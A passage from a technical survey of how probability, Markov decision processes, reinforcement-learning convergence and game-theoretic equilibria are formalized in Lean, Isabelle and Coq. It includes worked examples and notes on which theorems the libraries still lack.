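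### Martingales and stopping times

Mathlib represents the information available at each time by a filtration, which assigns to each time a collection of measurable sets that includes all the earlier collections. For an agent, the collection at time n contains the events whose occurrence is determined by the history up to time n. LeanBandits defines this filtration for its history measure.

A Bayesian agent's probability for a hypothesis is a martingale under the agent's own beliefs, which means the agent expects new evidence to leave that probability unchanged on average. In the example above, the agent starts with probability 1/2 for the first environment and expects its first action to succeed with probability (0.8 + 0.5)/2 = 0.65. A success raises the probability of the first environment to 0.4/0.65 ≈ 0.615, and a failure lowers it to 0.1/0.35 ≈ 0.286. The average is 0.65 · (0.4/0.65)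 + 0.35 · (0.1/0.35) = 0.5, the starting probability.

Kexing Ying and Rémy Degenne added Doob's martingale convergence theorems to Mathlib, and the proof of the disintegration theorem uses one of them. The convergence theorems imply that an agent is certain, by its own beliefs, that its probability for any hypothesis will converge to a limit. That limit may not match the truth if the agent's prior excludes the actual environment.

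Mathlib also has stopping times, which are random times that an agent can recognize when they arrive, such as "the first time my probability exceeds 0.9". By the optional stopping theorem, a martingale's expected value at a stopping time with a fixed upper bound equals its starting value. An agent therefore can't raise its expected probability for a hypothesis by choosing when to stop looking for evidence.

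Mathlib's definitions of filtration and martingale work for continuous time, but its versions of Doob's theorems cover only discrete time, which is enough for most theories of agents. More specialized convergence results can be proved in projects that build on Mathlib. For instance, *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) uses the Robbins–Siegmund theorem, which extends martingale convergence to processes with small upward drifts.

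### Brownian motion

Brownian motion is the standard model of continuous random movement, and a theory of agents that act in continuous time would probably need it. Degenne, Ledvinka and colleagues (2025) report a complete construction in *Formalization of Brownian motion in Lean*. They first specify the joint normal distribution of the process at any finite set of times, with covariance min(s, t) between times s and t. Kolmogorov's extension theorem gives a process with these distributions, but its paths need not be continuous. They then use the Kolmogorov–Chentsov theorem to replace it with a process that has continuous paths and almost surely agrees with the original at each fixed time.

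When the project began, Mathlib had the measure theory but no multivariate normal distributions, so the team had to add them. The team published a detailed plan of lemmas before opening the project to volunteers. Formalizing the plan revealed a small gap and some wrong constants.

In December 2025 the construction of Brownian motion was still in a separate repository, and its contributors were moving it into Mathlib. They had proved that the process after any fixed time is a new Brownian motion independent of the past, but had left to future work the same result for stopping times and the proof that Brownian motion is a martingale. *Brownian motion in Isabelle/HOL* (Pardillo Laursen, Foster and Post, 2024) constructs the process in another proof assistant as a step towards verifying robot controllers.

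### Probability distributions over policies

A policy kernel gives a random action after each history, whereas a distribution over policies gives an entire random policy at once. An agent might hold a distribution over policies as its belief about how another agent behaves.

This causes no difficulty if there are only countably many possible histories. A deterministic policy is then a countable list of actions, and Mathlib can build probability measures on such lists. One example is the infinite product measure, which Marion derived from the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem. Under this measure, the actions for different histories are independent.

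When an observation can be any real number, Mathlib's product measure still exists, but each of its measurable events depends on the policy's actions at only countably many observations. The event that the policy is continuous, for example, is not measurable. Computing the probability that a random policy takes some action at a random observation requires the map that sends a policy π and an observation x to π(x) to be measurable. In general, no choice of measurable sets on the space of functions makes this map measurable.

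Vandikas and Sotoudeh, in *Formalizing Quasi-Borel Spaces in Lean 4*, formalize an alternative that starts from random variables instead of measurable sets. A quasi-Borel space is a set X with a chosen collection of functions from the real numbers to X. One can think of the real number as a random seed and of each function in the collection as an allowed way to generate an element of X. The collection must satisfy three conditions:

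- Every constant function is allowed.
- If φ is allowed and f is a measurable function on the real numbers, then φ(f(r)) is allowed.
- One may divide the seeds into countably many measurable sets and use a different allowed function on each.

A probability measure on X consists of an allowed function and an ordinary probability measure on the seeds. Two such pairs count as the same measure if every suitable real-valued function has the same average under both.

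With this definition, the functions between two quasi-Borel spaces themselves form a quasi-Borel space. A way of generating policies from seeds is allowed if the action depends suitably on the seed and the observation together. The map from π and x to π(x) is then a valid map between quasi-Borel spaces. For standard Borel spaces, the new theory agrees with the usual one, so results about real-valued observations carry over.

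The library has over 8,000 lines and builds on Mathlib's measure theory. It covers products, function spaces, lists, quotients and probability measures, and it includes a proof that the order of two independent random choices doesn't matter. It also supports Mathlib's `fun_prop` tactic, which can automatically prove that many functions are of the allowed kind. Vandikas and Sotoudeh designed the library for probabilistic programming languages, but it doesn't yet support random programs with unrestricted recursion. They don't mention a disintegration theorem or a version of the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, so someone who wants an agent to update a belief about policies may have to translate the problem back to seeds and use Mathlib's theorems there.

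Many conjectures can avoid function spaces. If a finite list of real parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, determines each policy, a distribution over policies can be written as a distribution over those parameters. One kernel from pairs of parameters and histories to actions then describes the whole family of policies, and Mathlib's posterior applies directly. The quasi-Borel library is useful for statements about distributions over all measurable policies, or about agents that receive another agent's policy as an input.

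## Markov decision processes and reinforcement learning

The kernels in the previous section describe how an agent and its environment behave, but not how well the agent performs. A Markov decision process (MDP) adds rewards and simplifies the environment by making the next state depend only on the current state and action. It is the standard model in reinforcement learning, where an agent uses the rewards it receives to learn how to act.

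### Values and the Bellman equation

An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability p(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward r(s, a). A reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor with 0 ≤ γ < 1.

A policy can use the whole history and can choose at random. A stationary policy looks only at the current state and applies the same rule at every step. The value of a policy from state s is the expected discounted sum of rewards,

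E[r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …], with s₀ = s.

If no reward exceeds R in size, neither this sum nor its expectation exceeds R/(1 − γ). The optimal value V(s) is the least upper bound of the values of all policies. With finitely many actions, it satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

V(s) = maxₐ [r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)].

Suppose there are two states, A and B, and γ = 0.9. In A, the agent can stay for a reward of 1 or move to B for a reward of 0. In B, it receives 2 at every step forever. The equation for B is V(B) = 2 + 0.9 V(B), so V(B) = 20. Moving from A is worth 0.9 · 20 = 18. Staying forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and staying once before moving is worth 1 + 0.9 · 18 = 17.2. So V(A) = 18, and the agent should move immediately.

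Larger problems are harder because every state's value can depend on every other's. Value iteration starts with any guess for V and repeatedly replaces it with the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. This works because the replacement, called the Bellman operator, is a contraction. If two guesses differ by at most d in every state, then after the replacement they differ by at most c times d, where c is a fixed constant less than 1.

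1. For each state and action, the two expected values of the next state differ by at most d.
2. Discounting reduces this difference to at most γd. The reward is the same for both guesses, so it adds nothing.
3. If two lists of numbers differ by at most γd in each position, their maxima differ by at most γd too. The new guesses therefore differ by at most γd in every state.

By Banach's fixed-point theorem, a contraction on a complete metric space has exactly one fixed point, and repeated application converges to it from any starting point. The Bellman equation therefore has exactly one bounded solution. After k steps, the largest error in any state is at most γᵏ times the largest error at the start. In the example, starting from zero gives:

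| Steps | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 18 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 16.2 |
| 3 | 3.42 | 5.42 | 14.58 |
| 10 | 11.03 | 13.03 | 6.97 |
| 50 | 17.90 | 19.90 | 0.10 |

The largest error here is exactly 20 · 0.9ᵏ, so the bound can't be improved in general. The best action is clear long before the values are accurate. With the estimates from step 2, moving is worth 0.9 · 3.8 = 3.42 and staying is worth 1 + 0.9 · 1.9 = 2.71.

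### MDPs in Lean

In early December 2026, Mathlib appeared to have no definition of a Markov decision process (MDP). The closest material, in *Basic properties of the risk of an estimator*, is about a single decision, in which a statistician sees data that depend on an unknown parameter, makes an estimate and suffers a loss. Mathlib has the main ingredients for MDPs, including Markov kernels, the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem and Banach's fixed-point theorem. At least three downstream libraries define MDPs, each in a different way.

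The goal of mdplib is to provide verified algorithms for agents that avoid risk or don't fully trust their model of the environment. According to its documentation, *Formalizing Markov Decision Processes in Lean*, the library avoids Mathlib's measure theory because the definitions there can't be run as programs and work only with real numbers. Mathlib also has no quantiles, which several measures of risk require. In mdplib every sample space is finite, so there are no measurability conditions to check, and probabilities can be rational numbers, which Lean can calculate with exactly.

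Most of mdplib's finished theorems are about probability and risk. For instance, it has a program that computes value at risk and a proof that the program is correct. The value at risk at level α is the number v for which the probability of a result below v is at most α and the probability of a result of v or less is above α. If an agent gets 0 with probability 0.1 and 10 otherwise, its value at risk is 0 at level 0.05 and 10 at level 0.2.

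The part of mdplib about MDPs is much less complete. In November 2026 it defined finite MDPs and their histories, but its documentation listed no policies, value functions or Bellman equation. The library has functions that convert between histories and their positions in a numbered list, but the proof that these functions are inverses was unfinished. That proof would show that an MDP with S states and A actions has S·(S·A)ᵗ histories with t actions. A lemma about the lengths of histories and one about how quantiles change under increasing functions also lacked proofs, and the file for another measure of risk contained only notes.

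*TorchLean* (2026) presents a Lean library for neural networks that also covers MDPs. One version has finitely many states and actions, and another builds on Mathlib's Markov kernels. The main fields of the latter are:

```
transition : Kernel (S × A) S
reward     : S → A → ℝ
discount   : ℝ
```

For finite MDPs, TorchLean's *Finite Stochastic MDP Proofs* shows that the Bellman operator is a contraction, that it has at most one fixed point, and that the error after k steps is at most γᵏ times the initial error. It doesn't prove that a fixed point exists. Existence should follow easily from Mathlib's version of Banach's fixed-point theorem, once someone shows that TorchLean's measure of distance agrees with Mathlib's. More importantly, the file doesn't connect the fixed point with expected sums of rewards, so it doesn't establish that the fixed point is the best value any policy can achieve.

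The kernel version allows any measurable space of states. TorchLean's *Markov-Kernel MDP Proofs (Measure Theory)* again proves contraction and uniqueness, for bounded measurable value functions and finitely many actions. But a policy in *Measure-Theoretic Discounted MDPs (Markov Kernels)* can be any function from states to actions, measurable or not. If the policy isn't measurable, a single update can turn a measurable value function into one that isn't, and Mathlib's integral may then return 0 for the next expected value. The contraction theorem is still correct because it assumes measurable value functions, but anyone who calculates a policy's value by repeated updates must also assume that the policy is measurable.

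A paper about one decision problem can also be formalized when the library lacks the definitions it needs. *Optimal strategies in the all-heads coin game* (2026) has its own Lean definitions of the Bellman equation and optimal value for a single game. Claude helped to produce about 3,700 lines of Lean, and the author guided and reviewed the work. However, definitions written for one game are of little use for other games.

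### Learning from experience

Value iteration requires the transition probabilities, which a learning agent usually doesn't know. Q-learning instead keeps a table of estimates q(s, a) of the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. When the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in s′, it changes q(s, a) to

q(s, a) + α (r + γ max_b q(s′, b) − q(s, a)),

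where α is the step size. Suppose α = 0.1, the estimate for moving from A to B is 10, and the estimate for B is already 20. The move gives a reward of 0 and leads to a state worth 20, so the target is 0.9 · 20 = 18, and the estimate rises from 10 to 10.8.

Linear temporal-difference (TD) learning estimates the value of each state under a fixed policy as a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that describe the state. After each step, it adjusts the weights to bring the old state's estimate closer to the reward plus the discounted estimate for the new state.

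Shangtong Zhang's *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* gives the first machine-checked proofs that both methods converge with probability 1 when the data come from one continuous run. The theorems make these assumptions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and the agent follows a fixed policy.
- The Markov chain that this policy generates is irreducible, meaning it can get from any state to any other, and aperiodic, meaning its possible return times have no common divisor above 1. For Q-learning this applies to state–action pairs, so the policy must sometimes try every action in every state.
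- The step size at time t is 1/(t + 2)^ν, with ν strictly between 2/3 and 1.
- For linear TD, the features are linearly independent.

Under these assumptions, the Q-learning table converges to the optimal values. The weights in linear TD converge to the point where the average adjustment is zero. These weights give the true values only if some weighted sum of the features equals them.

These assumptions exclude the two-state example, since an agent in B can never return to A. They also exclude an agent that learns which actions are good and chooses them more often, because its policy changes. Zhang expects proofs about such agents to require major changes to the framework.

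The proof treats each update as an average update plus noise, and then shows that the noise can't stop the estimates from converging:

1. Choose a measure φ of the squared distance to the limit that the average update reduces. For linear TD, ordinary squared distance works. For Q-learning, the Bellman operator reduces the largest error in the table, but the largest error isn't a smooth function. Zhang therefore uses (Σ|errorᵢ|ᵖ)^(2/p), which is smooth and close to the square of the largest error when p is large.
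2. If the noise has mean zero given the past, the expected next value of φ is at most (1 − C₁α)φ + C₂α², for some constants C₁ and C₂.
3. The Robbins–Siegmund theorem then implies that φ tends to 0 with probability 1.

The required p can be large. Suppose γ = 0.9 and there are four state–action pairs, the rarest of which comes up 10% of the time. The average update for the rarest pair is a tenth as strong as a full Bellman update. The guaranteed contraction factor is therefore 1 − 0.1 · (1 − 0.9) = 0.99, and p must satisfy 0.99 · 4^(1/p) < 1, so p must be at least 138.

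When the samples are independent, this argument is enough, and it allows any positive step sizes whose sum is infinite and whose squares have a finite sum. In a continuous run, however, each state depends on the last, so the noise doesn't have mean zero. Zhang groups the steps into blocks and compares the estimates only at the start of each block. Because the starting state soon has little effect on the chain's distribution, the noise in a block splits into a part with mean zero and a small remainder. The requirement that ν exceed 2/3 comes from this technique and isn't a limit of the algorithms.

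Missing background material affected how Zhang's project was carried out but did not prevent the proof. The standard convergence proofs compare the algorithm with a differential equation, but Mathlib has few results about differential equations and control theory, so Zhang chose a different method. One seemingly obvious formula took about 1,000 lines, roughly 10% of the project. It states that, given the current state, the expected update some steps later is an average weighted by the chain's transition probabilities. Lean's definition of conditional expectation is abstract, and its measure on infinite sequences is for general history-dependent processes, so Zhang had to specialize both to Markov chains. Degenne had described this kind of link between a process and its kernels as missing from Mathlib.

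Other projects may not have to repeat this work, because Zhang's *RL Theory in Lean* arranges its files like Mathlib's so that parts can be moved there easily. The files include a proof that an irreducible, aperiodic finite Markov chain has exactly one stationary distribution, which gives the long-run share of time the chain spends in each state.

### More complete libraries in Isabelle and Coq

Isabelle's coverage of MDPs is more complete than Lean's. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2022), in *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes*, start with policies that can use the whole history and choose at random. They define a policy's value from the distribution over infinite histories, as textbooks do. The main steps are:

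1. For any policy and starting state, some policy that uses only the current state and the time gives the same probabilities for the state and action at each step. The two policies therefore have the same value.
2. The Bellman operator has exactly one fixed point, and it equals the optimal value over all policies.
3. If some action attains the maximum in every state, the stationary policy that always takes such an action is optimal. This is guaranteed if each state has finitely many available actions.

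These results cover discrete sets of states, finite or infinite. The current version of the Isabelle library, described in *Markov Decision Processes with Rewards* (Schäffeler and Abdulaziz, 2026), also has results on policies that come within any chosen ε of the optimum.

For finite MDPs, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz also verify executable programs, including one for policy iteration, which alternates between calculating the current policy's value and improving the policy. Their value iteration program can stop once two successive value estimates differ by less than ε(1 − γ)/(2γ) in every state. The resulting policy is then within ε of optimal, and the test doesn't require knowing the optimal value.

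Computing with exact fractions makes the verified programs slow. In tests with a four-hour limit, value iteration with exact arithmetic solved 24 of 47 planning problems. The number rose to 40 when a fast unverified program did most of the computation and verified code performed only the last step. That step is enough to guarantee the result because the contraction argument works from any starting estimate, even an incorrect one.

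Schäffeler and Abdulaziz also found errors in a standard textbook. One proof for a faster form of value iteration assumed without justification that an optimal choice exists at each step. They filled this gap and changed the algorithm's final step so that they could prove its accuracy.

*Formalising the Foundations of Discrete Reinforcement Learning in Isabelle/HOL* (Chevallier and Fleuriot, 2021) covers only finite MDPs but uses the matrices familiar to reinforcement learning researchers. It proves that an optimal policy exists, that value iteration reaches any desired accuracy in finite time, and that policy iteration finds an exactly optimal policy. Work in Isabelle has continued with *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration* (2024) and *Path Abstraction for Markov Reward Models* (November 2026).

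*CertRL* (Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues, 2020) proves in Coq that value iteration converges for finite MDPs and that policy improvement works. For infinite runs, it proves optimality only among stationary policies, which is weaker than the Isabelle result. Its proofs avoid a separate argument about limits by using the rule that if one application of the Bellman operator doesn't increase a guess in any state, the guess is an upper bound on the optimal value. In the two-state example, a guess of 20 for both states becomes 19 for A and 20 for B, so neither optimal value can exceed 20.

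Lean can't import these theorems directly, but their proofs are detailed enough to guide a translation, so adding the missing results about finite MDPs should take little mathematical insight.

### What theories of agents still need

With finitely many actions, an agent can list the actions in a fixed order and take the first with the highest value, and this choice is measurable if the action values are. With infinitely many, there may be no best action. For example, if action n gives a reward of 1 − 1/n, every action is worse than the next. Even when each state has a best action, the function that picks one may not be measurable. A Lean library would need a measurable selection theorem, which gives conditions under which a measurable choice exists. TorchLean's optimality results avoid these problems by requiring finitely many actions. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz define MDPs on general spaces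 but prove their results about optimal policies only for discrete ones.

Agents also usually can't see the full state. The standard approach is to build a new MDP whose states are the agent's beliefs, which are probability distributions over the possible hidden states. Even with two hidden states, a belief can be any number from 0 to 1, so a library for finite MDPs is not enough. TorchLean's kernel version could represent these beliefs if there are finitely many actions, but someone would have to define the transition between beliefs and prove that the new MDP has the same optimal value as the original problem. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz leave partial observation to future work.

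*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) defines a one-step version in Lean, including beliefs, observations and posteriors. It proves that the value of an observation is never negative and equals the expected regret of keeping the action that was best beforehand. Suppose two hidden states are equally likely, and each of two actions gives a reward of 1 in a different state and 0 in the other. Without an observation, either action has an expected reward of 0.5. An observation that reveals the state raises this to 1. The gain of 0.5 equals the expected regret, because the original choice misses a reward of 1 half the time. A theory of agents would need to extend this to many steps, where actions affect both the hidden state and later observations.

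Environments that depend on the whole history are easier to define, because Mathlib's Ionescu-Tulcea theorem and Lean Machine Learning already allow them, but a theory of value for them is missing. Treating each history as a state turns any such environment into an MDP, so the Bellman equation applies. But no history occurs twice in a run, so Zhang's learning theorems, which rely on returning to the same states, don't apply. An agent can learn in such an environment only if what happens after one history gives information about what happens after others.

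Average reward per step is an alternative for agents that shouldn't favour the near future. In the two-state example, moving to B immediately and moving after a million steps both give an average of 2, because a finite delay doesn't change the long-run average. Without discounting, the Bellman operator is no longer a contraction, since adding 1 to every estimate adds 1 to every result. The average may fail to converge if the agent alternates between ever longer periods of high and low reward, so a definition has to specify an upper or lower limit. None of the three Lean libraries lists a theory of optimal average reward. Zhang's result on stationary distributions supplies one part, since it determines the long-run average for a fixed policy when the chain is irreducible and aperiodic. Machine-checked proofs would be valuable here, because Zhang reports that an earlier peer-reviewed paper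 on learning with average reward contained an invalid proof of a major result.

Some questions in agent foundations are about many possible goals at once, such as whether most reward functions lead agents to keep their options open. Answering them requires knowing how the set of optimal policies depends on the reward. Suppose staying in A gives a reward of x instead of 1. Staying forever is then worth 10x, and moving is still worth 18. Moving is the only optimal choice if x < 1.8, staying is the only optimal choice if x > 1.8, and both are optimal if x = 1.8. If x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, moving is optimal with probability 0.9.

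In any finite MDP, a fixed policy's value is a linear function of the rewards. A stationary policy is optimal exactly when no single change of action improves its value in any state. This condition is a finite set of linear inequalities in the rewards, so the rewards that make a given policy optimal form a convex region with flat faces. Chevallier and Fleuriot prove the matrix formula that makes the value linear in Isabelle. None of the three Lean libraries lists a definition of the set of optimal policies or describes how that set changes with the reward, but both the definition and the argument above should be short to formalize. The harder part of a claim about "most" reward functions is choosing a probability distribution over rewards, since the answer can depend on that choice. If x were uniform between 0 and 10, moving would be optimal with probability only 0.18.

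## Games and equilibrium

An MDP has fixed transition probabilities. When the environment contains other agents, each agent's best action depends on what the others do, so there may be no single optimal policy. Game theorists therefore study equilibria, which are combinations of choices where no agent can do better by changing only its own choice.

### Finite games

A finite strategic game has finitely many players, each with a finite set of strategies, and assigns each player a payoff for every profile, which is a choice of one strategy per player. *EconCSLib* (Bei, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a library for computational economics, defines a strategic game in Lean as a type of strategies for each player and a function that maps any profile to a payoff for each player. The definition doesn't require finitely many players or strategies. Theorems that need finiteness add it as a hypothesis.

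In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Whatever the two show, the loser would do better by switching, so no pair of choices is stable.

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's strategies. Players randomize independently, and each tries to maximize their expected payoff. A Nash equilibrium is a profile of mixed strategies in which no player can raise their expected payoff by changing only their own strategy. In matching pennies, it is an equilibrium for both players to show heads with probability 1/2, because every strategy then has an expected payoff of 0. Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies.

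### The Nash map

One proof uses a map that moves each player towards strategies that would do better. The gain of strategy a for player i is the amount by which i's expected payoff would rise if i switched to a, or 0 if it wouldn't rise. The map adds each strategy's gain to its probability σᵢ(a) and rescales:

new σᵢ(a) = (σᵢ(a) + gainᵢ(a)) / (1 + Σ_b gainᵢ(b)).

Suppose both players in matching pennies show heads. The second player loses 1 and would win 1 by switching to tails, a gain of 2. The map changes the second player's strategy as follows:

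| Strategy | Old probability | Gain | Sum | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heads | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| tails | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2/3 |

The first player has nothing to gain and stays with heads.

At an equilibrium every gain is 0, so the map changes nothing. Conversely, every fixed point of the map is an equilibrium:

1. Let G be the sum of player i's gains. At a fixed point, the formula gives G · σᵢ(a) = gainᵢ(a) for every strategy a.
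2. Player i's expected payoff is the average of what the individual strategies would earn, weighted by σᵢ. Some strategy with positive probability therefore earns no more than the average, and its gain is 0.
3. For that strategy, step 1 says that G times a positive number is 0. So G = 0, and no single strategy is an improvement.
4. A mixed strategy earns an average of what single strategies earn, so no mixed strategy is an improvement either.

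The remaining step, showing that the map has a fixed point, uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem: every continuous map from a nonempty compact convex subset of ℝᵈ to itself has a fixed point. Banach's theorem, which was used to solve the Bellman equation, doesn't apply because the Nash map need not be a contraction. Close to the equilibrium of matching pennies, for example, each application of the map multiplies the players' distance from it by about 1.4.

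Cīrulis (2024) asked on the Lean forum, in *Basics of game theory?*, what Lean had on the subject, and others discussed whether proving Nash's theorem requires Brouwer's. One participant pointed out that Brouwer's theorem can be derived from Nash's, so there is no easy way to avoid it. Two-player zero-sum games such as matching pennies are an exception, because the duality theorem of linear programming is enough to prove that they have equilibria.

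### Mathlib's missing theorems

Mathlib had no game theory module in mid-2026, according to LeanEval's *Nash equilibrium existence theorem*, a page of the lean-eval benchmark. It did have `stdSimplex`, the set of probability vectors on a finite set, which can represent mixed strategies. LeanEval's *Brouwer fixed-point theorem* lists Brouwer's theorem as also missing from Mathlib. LeanEval's *Schauder fixed-point theorem* mentions an open pull request for Brouwer's theorem and says that part of the work on Sperner's lemma, which can be used to prove Brouwer's theorem combinatorially, was already in Mathlib.

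There is no sign that either gap had closed by early December. Reservoir's *Game Theory in Lean4* documents a broad downstream library that follows Mathlib's releases but still gets its fixed-point theorems from a separate package.

Brendan Murphy had proved Brouwer's theorem years earlier in Lean 3, the previous version of the language, using homology, a method for detecting holes in spaces. When metakuntyyy (2024), in *Brouwer's theorem*, wanted to port the proof for use in game theory, the latest version of Murphy's project no longer compiled. Mathlib had also reorganized its homological algebra, so experienced contributors recommended rewriting the proof with the old code as a detailed plan. Proofs outside Mathlib can become unusable if nobody maintains them.

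Existing formal proofs can also be hard to find. The benchmark's page states that no formalization of Nash's theorem was found in any major proof assistant, but a Lean proof had been public since September 2025.

### From Scarf's theorem to Nash's

That proof came from a group at Xiamen University Malaysia. Lyu (2025) announced the first part on September 6 in *Formalization of Brouwer's Fixed point Theorem*. By September 25, forum users were discussing the proof of Nash's theorem in *Nash equilibrium in finite games (Using Brouwer fixed point)*, a thread that Morrison (2025) opened. *Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean* (Lyu and Li, 2026) describes the whole argument, which avoids homology and starts from a counting theorem by Herbert Scarf.

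Scarf's theorem is about a finite set T of points and a finite set of colours, with one linear ordering of T for each colour. A cell is a set σ of points together with a nonempty set C of colours such that, for every point y in T, the ordering for some colour in C puts y at or below every point of σ. A room is a cell with as many colours as points, and a door is a cell with one more colour than points. Removing a point from a room, or adding a colour to it, gives one of its doors if the result is still a cell.

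Once each point of T has a colour, a room is colourful if C consists of exactly the colours of its points. By the theorem, the number of colourful rooms is odd, so there is at least one.

To see why, we choose a colour, say red, and use only doors for which red is the one colour in C that no point of σ has. Exactly one of these doors leads outside, and each of the others joins two rooms. A colourful room has one of these doors, and any other room has two or none. We enter from outside and leave each room by its second door. The walk can't return to a room or get back outside, so it must end in a colourful room. Similar walks join the remaining colourful rooms in pairs, so the total is odd. Lyu and Li prove the same result in Lean by counting pairs of doors and rooms.

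Let f be a continuous map from the set of probability vectors with n coordinates to itself. Brouwer's theorem for f then follows in five steps:

1. For a whole number m, let T be the grid of probability vectors whose coordinates are multiples of 1/m. There is one colour for each coordinate, and the ordering for colour i compares the i-th coordinates, with a rule for ties.
2. Give each grid point x a colour i for which f(x)ᵢ ≥ xᵢ. There is always one, because the coordinates of x and f(x) both sum to 1.
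3. Take a colourful room. Its points differ by less than 2(n + 1)/m in each coordinate, and their coordinates for colours outside C are below (n + 1)/m.
4. Repeat this for larger and larger m. By compactness, some sequence of these rooms with the same C shrinks to a single point z. The coordinates of z outside C are 0. For each i in C, every room has a point with f(x)ᵢ ≥ xᵢ, so f(z)ᵢ ≥ zᵢ by continuity.
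5. The coordinates of z in C sum to 1, and those of f(z) sum to at most 1. None of the inequalities can therefore be strict, and f(z) = z.

Nash's theorem involves one probability vector per player, and Lyu and Li combine these into a single longer vector. In matching pennies, for example, the strategies (1/3, 2/3) and (1, 0) become (1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 0). To recover the strategies, they rescale each player's part to sum to 1. This fails for a vector like (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0), where the second player's part is all zeros, so they first move such vectors towards the uniform one. This step doesn't change vectors that came from a pair of mixed strategies. They then apply Brouwer's theorem to the combined vectors to get a fixed point of the Nash map.

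The formalization has 4,768 lines, of which 2,600 are for Scarf's theorem and 584, or about 12%, are in the file on games and the Nash map. Most of the work was therefore on background material. It did not require a large team, though. In April 2025, in the thread that Cīrulis started, Jia-Jun Ma described the Scarf part as a student project.

A forum user asked whether the code could be extended to show that almost all games have an odd number of equilibria. Lyu thought Scarf's theorem might make this possible, but another user replied that someone would first have to define "almost all".

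The walk through the rooms is also related to how hard equilibria are to find. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a path of this kind guarantees a solution but may be exponentially long. An optional package for *Game Theory in Lean4* proves that finding an exact equilibrium of a two-player game with integer payoffs is PPAD-complete, so a fast way to find one would give a fast way to solve every problem in PPAD. A theory of agents with limited computation therefore can't assume they play an equilibrium just because one exists. The package uses Complexitylib and CSLib, and its developers are waiting for a newer Mathlib release before they merge it.

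### Isabelle and Coq

Isabelle's analysis library already had Brouwer's theorem, so *Nash Equilibria for Finite Games in Isabelle/HOL* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) could apply it directly to the Nash map. The paper also proves that a game has an equilibrium without randomization if some function of the strategy profile increases whenever a player gains by switching strategy, since a profile that maximizes this function is an equilibrium.

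Their theorem about mixed strategies requires all players to have the same set of strategies, whereas Lyu and Li's doesn't. The restriction makes a mixed profile an ordinary vector, to which Isabelle's theorems about compactness and continuity apply. The theorem loses little generality, because one can give a player with too few strategies extra copies of an existing one and add up the copies' probabilities afterwards.

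Ramos and colleagues describe an older Coq library by Bagnall, Merten and Stewart as broader than their own. The library is about algorithmic game theory, which includes questions about how much a group loses when each member acts selfishly. It covers approximate equilibria and smooth games, with applications to routing and congestion.

### Other equilibrium concepts

Theories of agents often need more than Nash equilibrium in a one-shot game. Nearly all of this is available in Lean, but outside Mathlib:

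| Subject | Definition | Main theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Kakutani's theorem | available | proved in a separate package |
| Correlated equilibrium | available | existence proved |
| Hidden information | available | Kuhn's theorem proved |
| Bayesian games | available for discrete distributions | existence not listed |
| Repeated games | available | approximate folk theorem proved |
| Programs that read each other's code | missing | missing |

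Most of the theorems in the table come from the first version of the game theory library, which Reservoir's *GameTheory (Lean 4)* describes as of June 2026. Its developers closed that version in August and redesigned the library. Reservoir reports that the first version's final release fails to build on Lean 4.32.2. The current documentation covers the same subjects but doesn't mention Kuhn's theorem or the folk theorem by name, and some groups of theorems are still partial or planned. The new version may therefore lack some of the theorems in the table.

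**Kakutani's theorem** extends Brouwer's to maps that assign a set of points to each point, and guarantees that some point belongs to its own set. This is useful because a player can have many best responses. For example, if the first player in matching pennies shows heads half the time, every strategy is a best response for the second. LeanEval's *Kakutani fixed-point theorem* states the theorem with the benchmark's own definition of continuity for set-valued maps. The game theory library takes its proof of Kakutani's theorem from the same separate package as its proof of Brouwer's.

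In a **correlated equilibrium**, players can act on a shared random signal. Suppose two drivers meet at a junction. A driver who goes alone gets 1, a driver who waits gets 0, and both get −10 if both go. In the only symmetric Nash equilibrium, each goes with probability 1/11 and has an expected payoff of 0. A traffic light that lets one of them go at random gives each an expected payoff of 0.5, and neither gains by disobeying it. Nash's theorem implies that correlated equilibria exist, because every Nash equilibrium is one.

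**Hidden information** arises in games in extensive form, where players move in sequence and may not see everything that has happened. A player can choose a complete plan at random before the game or randomize separately at each decision, as the policy kernels of Lean Machine Learning do. By Kuhn's theorem, the two methods are equivalent if players remember what they have seen and done. Suppose instead that an agent moves left or right twice but forgets its first move. If it chooses "always left" or "always right" with equal probability beforehand, its two moves always match, and both directions are equally likely. It can't achieve this by randomizing separately at each move. Bei and colleagues also have games in extensive form, but list Kuhn's theorem only as a target.

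**Bayesian games** give each player a private type, such as its goals, drawn from a known distribution. With finitely many types and actions, each player has finitely many strategies, which are rules assigning an action to each type, so the existence of an equilibrium should follow easily from Nash's theorem. Continuous type distributions are harder because they involve general measurable games, which are outside the library's core and need new definitions. The first version also includes Aumann's agreement theorem, which shows that agents with the same prior can't knowingly disagree about the probability of an event.

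Repeated games let agents reward and punish each other. In one prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. If each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever, a player who defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round. With a discount factor of δ, cooperation is an equilibrium when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 1/2. The folk theorem generalizes this result. If players are patient enough, equilibria can come arbitrarily close to any achievable payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others can force on them. Probability distributions over infinite plays are still experimental in the library, although Mathlib's Ionescu-Tulcea theorem can construct them.

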